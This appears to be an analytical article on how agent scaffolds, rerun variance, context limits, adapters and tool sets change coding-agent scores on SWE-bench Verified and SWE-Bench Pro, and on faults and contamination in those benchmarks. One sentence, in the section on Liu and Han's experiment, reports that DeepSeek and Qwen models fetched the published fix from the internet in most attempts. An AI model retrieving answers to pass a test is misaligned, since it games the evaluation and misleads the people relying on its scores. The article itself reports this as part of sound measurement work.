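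A model's score can also differ between two common scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard scaffold of Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety got 51.4% for the same model in Terminus-2. That 5.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in Scale AI's scaffold.

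Models sometimes score higher in a common scaffold than in their makers' own products. Vals AI found two such cases on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent but 85.8% in Claude Code. The products were much faster and cost about half as much per task or less, so they may have stopped work on each task sooner. A common-scaffold score therefore can't be treated as a minimum for the score a model would get in its maker's product, and no fixed correction will convert one into the other.

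### Bash-only scores beside the labs' own

Guo and colleagues collected published results for many model-scaffold pairs. For four models, their survey includes both a mini-SWE-agent score and a score from the lab's own setup.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Lab's own set-up | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |
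| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |

The gap is smaller for newer models, as one would expect if stronger models need less help from their scaffolds. But these pairs are not controlled tests. Guo and colleagues caution that model versions, reasoning settings and retry budgets do not always match, and that outsiders cannot inspect the labs' scaffolds. Opus 4.5 had a bash-only score of 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% at medium effort. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower published score of 62.3% would cut its gap to 9.5 points.

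The smallest gap could be noise, since Vals AI also ran Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent and got 76.4%, slightly above Google's own figure. Despite their caution, Guo and colleagues attribute the labs' remaining advantage of 2 to 4 points to the scaffolds, but their data can't establish that. The table supports the looser conclusion that labs' scores in 2025 tended to be higher than bash-only scores, sometimes by as much as a new model generation adds.

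The same survey gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across scaffolds, but this exaggerates the scaffolds' effect because it mixes versions of the model. The lowest score dates from June 2024, before Anthropic updated the model that October. Without that score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or less than 5 points.

### Standardise or disclose

Epoch's December 2025 post recommends choosing the scaffold according to the question. For comparing models, it recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, because evaluators who customise the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. For measuring the best that current AI can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code, although the results are harder to reproduce. Epoch added results from Claude Code and Codex to its hub the day after the February rebuild, so the hub now covers both approaches.

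Scale AI also runs standardised leaderboards for SWE-Bench Pro, one for public tasks and one for commercial code. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, lists those results beside companies' self-reported scores.

Zhang and colleagues think a standard scaffold is useful but not enough, because a ranking from one scaffold may not hold in another. They point to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tested models on a small subset of Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of those tasks in SWE-agent but 34% in the project's general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues also expect companies, which compete on their scaffolds, to resist a single standard.

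Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "Harness Card" listing the step limits, sandbox, permissions, tools and their error messages, rules for shortening the history and for retrying, logs, and checks on the model's output. They also recommend that evaluators comparing models either hold the scaffold fixed or test several models in several scaffolds. They concede that disclosure alone may not stop a company from picking whichever scaffold makes its model score best.

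*Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that leaderboard operators require each entry to list the model, the scaffold version, the dataset version and a digital fingerprint of the test environment. Each entry would also need at least one experiment that changed something other than the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) offers a format for describing a scaffold, including changes made during a run.

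The experiment is the most valuable of these requirements. It could have shown, for example, how much Anthropic's two added prompt sentences contributed to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. A common scaffold can't measure such effects. As *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out, fixing the scaffold lets evaluators compare models, but measuring the scaffold's effect requires changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed.

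### Faults in the tasks themselves

All these proposals assume that the tasks and tests are sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the company's withdrawal from the benchmark that February. Of the 138 tasks it audited, 35.5% had tests that required specific implementation details. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't mention.

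OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the answers. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to try to get the same information from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the issue. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. Having seen the answers raises a model's scores in any scaffold.

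By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in Vals AI's bash-only runs, failing only 15 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in about 82 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 67 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Either it had learned details of the fixes in training, or many of the faults were less serious than OpenAI believed. Using a common scaffold does not show which explanation is correct. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Replying to OpenAI's decision on Hacker News, one of SWE-bench's creators agreed that the benchmark was saturated but said it could still track models that had not yet reached the top scores.

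Passing the tests also doesn't make a patch acceptable to a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from runs that Epoch had published, along with the original human fixes, without knowing who or what had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR measured the models against that baseline. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, and others did not fix the problem or broke other code. METR noted that the models, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

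SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, turned out to have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass. In September 2026, Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a checked set of 642 public tasks.

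Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified on its hub but now labels it "Flawed". It gives no reason for the label there, and still cites its own 2025 estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, well below the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit.

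## Experiments that change only the scaffold, 2026

In 2026 several research groups ran experiments that kept the model and the tasks fixed and changed only the scaffold. Comparisons of published scores can't isolate the scaffold's effect in this way. Some of the experiments found score gaps of less than 2 points, and one found a gap of more than 50.

### Variation between reruns

Part of the difference in score between any two runs is due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve systems ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The systems combined three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Each system's best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than its worst. When Yang and colleagues reran SWE-agent six times in 2024, the difference was 1.3 points.

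Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the servers' arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. In two such runs on a Django task, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, and later put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

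The more scores vary between reruns, the more runs a comparison needs. If the standard deviation between reruns is σ points and the true gap between two systems is Δ points, each system needs about 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per system, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. A 10-point gap will usually show up in a single run of each system.

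### Three scaffolds measured against reruns

In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold changes a score more than rerunning the same scaffold does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Claude Code and OpenCode provide file tools and shorten the history when it grows long, while mini-SWE-agent provides only a shell and keeps the full history.

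Liu and Han divided SWE-bench Verified into a hard set of the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a developer more than an hour, and a large set of 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. They also cut off internet access, because in earlier runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

On the hard set, no scaffold led consistently. Each of the three scored highest with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for highest with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds' scores differed by at most 1.5 points, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

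Four of the models also ran on the large set. Where the table gives two scores, the second is a rerun.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Comparing three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models gives twelve differences in score. For eight of them, the whole 90% confidence interval lay within 5 points of zero. This is stronger evidence that the scaffolds perform similarly than the lack of a significant difference, which may only mean that an experiment was too small. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

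Liu and Han also counted the tasks whose outcome changed between two runs. On the hard set, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did a different scaffold, while a different model changed 26%. If a scaffold suited particular tasks, it should outperform others on those tasks repeatedly, but Liu and Han found no sign of this. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs. The same scaffold solved the task both times in 5 of these cases, and each scaffold solved it once in the other 7.

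The hard set has only 45 tasks, too few to reveal much about a single model. The statistical test uses only the tasks that one run solved and the other failed, typically about six. If one scaffold won all six, the result would barely be significant, because chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. The test would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time. On the large set, with one run of each scaffold, it would detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five. The test could therefore have missed real effects of 2 to 4 points on a single model, and some new model releases have gained no more than that.

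Results from a single run can be misleading, as they were for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first run on the large set, its scores with the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over the two runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

The clearest exception to the pattern was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the large set. The probable cause is a limit of 32,000 tokens on a single response. When a response hit its limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Liu and Han then reran 73 affected tasks twice with each of two limits. Out of 146 attempts with each limit, 86 succeeded with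 the lower one and 99 with the higher one, a difference just short of statistical significance.

OpenCode also had the largest lead, 14 points over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set. It solved 27 tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Luck probably inflated this lead, since it was the largest of 21 differences on a small set. Over the hard and large sets together, OpenCode's lead with this model works out to about 3 points.

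### The SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, also published in October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the repaired benchmark's 642 tasks. They tested three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi (another coding agent with file tools), and counted one attempt per task.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
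| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Inkling's gap is too large to be luck, since 66 tasks were solved only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi.

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 0.36%. They attributed the remaining 65% to variation between attempts. But each system attempted each task only once, so the 65% also includes any variation that arises because some scaffolds suit particular tasks better than others.

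These percentages make the differences look smaller than they are because they are shares of the squared variation in individual successes and failures. The model accounts for 2.65%, yet the models' average scores were 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, a range that would matter to anyone choosing a model. The model's share is about nine times the scaffold's, but the typical difference in points between models is only about three times that between scaffolds, because the shares are based on squares.

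Even that ratio may not hold for other tasks or models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added very little. All three models were strong, and including a weak one would have raised the model's share. The scaffold's share is also based on an average across models, which hides cases where a scaffold helps one model and hurts another.

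### Running out of context

The largest effects in other experiments came from conditions mostly avoided by Liu and Han, and by Dan and colleagues, such as a small context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, August 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold. The first kept the full history and stopped when the history no longer fit in the window. The second began shortening old tool outputs when the window was half full, leaving the newest four intact and cutting older ones more heavily. It also prevented some common command errors and told the model to change approach when it kept repeating a failed command.

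With a window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration raised the number of tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. It solved 34 tasks that the first did not and failed 5 that the first solved, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Three other models also improved, although one of those gains was not statistically significant. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the advantage disappeared, and the two configurations solved 102 and 101 tasks. The experiment does not separate the effect of shortening the history from the effect of the reminders and command fixes.

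In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on all of SWE-bench Verified. They tested four models with several methods of shortening the history and compared the results with runs that stopped when the context window was full.

| Context window (tokens) | Average gain from shortening the history |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 points |
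| 64,000 | 15.9 points |
| 96,000 | 5.5 points |
| 128,000 | 2.7 points |

Over the same range, the share of unshortened runs that overflowed the window fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. Liu and Han's results also suggest that overflow lowers scores only slightly when the window is large. With Qwen3.8-27B and a window of 131,000 tokens, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts on the hard set overflowed, but the other two scaffolds together solved only 3 of those 11 tasks.

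### Broken connections

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap of more than 50 points. It tested OpenClaw, a scaffold for general-purpose assistants, on 350 tasks in eight programming languages. With the same model, GLM 5.1, OpenClaw scored 19.3% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs. Liu and Han quote slightly different figures, 19.1% and 73.4%.

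With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out the patch, including exact line numbers and surrounding code, and the grader could not apply 69.1% of these patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and separate software generated the patch from the changes, which cut the failures to below 1.5%. The patches that did apply under the minimal adapter solved their tasks about 62% of the time. Most of the gap therefore came from how the system submitted its work, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenClaw helps a model fix code.

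Smaller faults of this kind affected the other experiments. OpenCode tries to download a search program when it first runs, and the download fails offline. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one model on the hard set. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, thirteen attempts failed because Pi and OpenCode used a different version of Node, the software that runs JavaScript, than the grader did.

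### Unfamiliar tools

A scaffold can also lower a score if it lacks tools the model has learned to use. Fan and colleagues replaced their file and search tools with only a shell and measured the change on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Full set of tools | Shell only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6 |
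| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2 |

The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that had been removed, apparently because of its training. Mistral Medium 3.5 ended about a third of its shell-only attempts without editing any file, against 1.2% with the full set of tools. It scored highest of the four models with the full set, but its score fell the most without it, so a model's overall strength does not determine how well it performs with only a shell. A bash-only ranking could seriously underrate such a model.

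Training on one scaffold may make this problem worse. Liu and Han report that Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) found that models given extra training on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points in another scaffold, while the original models' scores varied far less. But Bjarnason and colleagues' results include a counterexample. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained with the R2E-Gym scaffold, scored 34.4% in that scaffold and 31.4% in nano-agent, which none of the models had seen in training. The original Qwen3-32B lost more, falling from 23.9% to 16.4%.

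Devstral-2 had the largest gap between scaffolds in the same experiment, averaging 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym over ten runs each, a difference too large to be due to chance. R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per attempt and nano-agent allowed 500. The different limits may have contributed to the gap, and so may the format of the tools. The scaffold also changed how the models compared. Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview scored almost the same in R2E-Gym but were 32 points apart in nano-agent.

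### Stronger and weaker models

Zheng and colleagues also ran three models in seven scaffolds, three times each, using the full adapters. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was about 10 points each for GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the weakest model, Inkling, was also the most affected by the scaffold. Both results fit Epoch AI's view that weaker models are more sensitive to scaffolds, although strong models' scores also have less room to vary as they approach 100%.

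Much of the spread comes from GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to save tokens, which scored lowest with all three models. Leaving out GenericAgent and a modified version of it reduces the gaps to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points. Hermes Agent scored highest with every model, whereas Liu and Han found no consistent leader. The results likely differ because Liu and Han compared established coding agents, while Zheng and colleagues mostly compared general-purpose assistants of more varied quality.

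Strong models also seem to depend less on particular tools. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in three variants of Claude Code: one without editing tools, one without the shell, and one from a release a year older. It solved 34 to 37 of the 45 hard tasks in these variants, and 35 or 36 in the normal version. In 2024, removing SWE-agent's edit command had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite by 7.7 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because 45 tasks are too few to detect a small loss.

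The most likely explanation for why some experiments found small effects and others large ones is that a scaffold has little influence on the score once the model has enough context, a working connection to the benchmark and tools it can use. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied all three conditions together.

### Tokens and cost

Scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. In Liu and Han's experiment, with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard set, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts with Claude Code and 36 with OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

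A scaffold sends its instructions and tool descriptions to the model again at every step. If these take *P* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens to the history, a run of *n* steps sends roughly *nP* + *gn*²/2 tokens. *P* was about 16,600 in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took similar numbers of steps, but Claude Code cost about twice as much because it sent more input at each step. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent took 141. This made mini-SWE-agent's history so long that it used the most tokens, despite having the shortest instructions.

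Dan and colleagues found a smaller difference in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in the agents Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. The same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between agents, and with so few tasks, even the largest gap was only borderline statistically significant. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

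The 40-fold ratio is probably too high. Goose's reported total for one of the models is about 13,000 tokens per task, or little more than 700 per turn, which is less than mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone took up in Liu and Han's experiment. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out much of the text that Goose resends each turn, while the counts for the other two scaffolds include it. Vats and Golev said that differences in token accounting might contribute to the ratio, but considered it robust. They also equated it with roughly 40 times the cost, although most of the tokens in a long run are repeated history, which model providers usually discount. DeepSeek, for example, charged about 3% of the normal input price for repeated text in Liu and Han's experiment.
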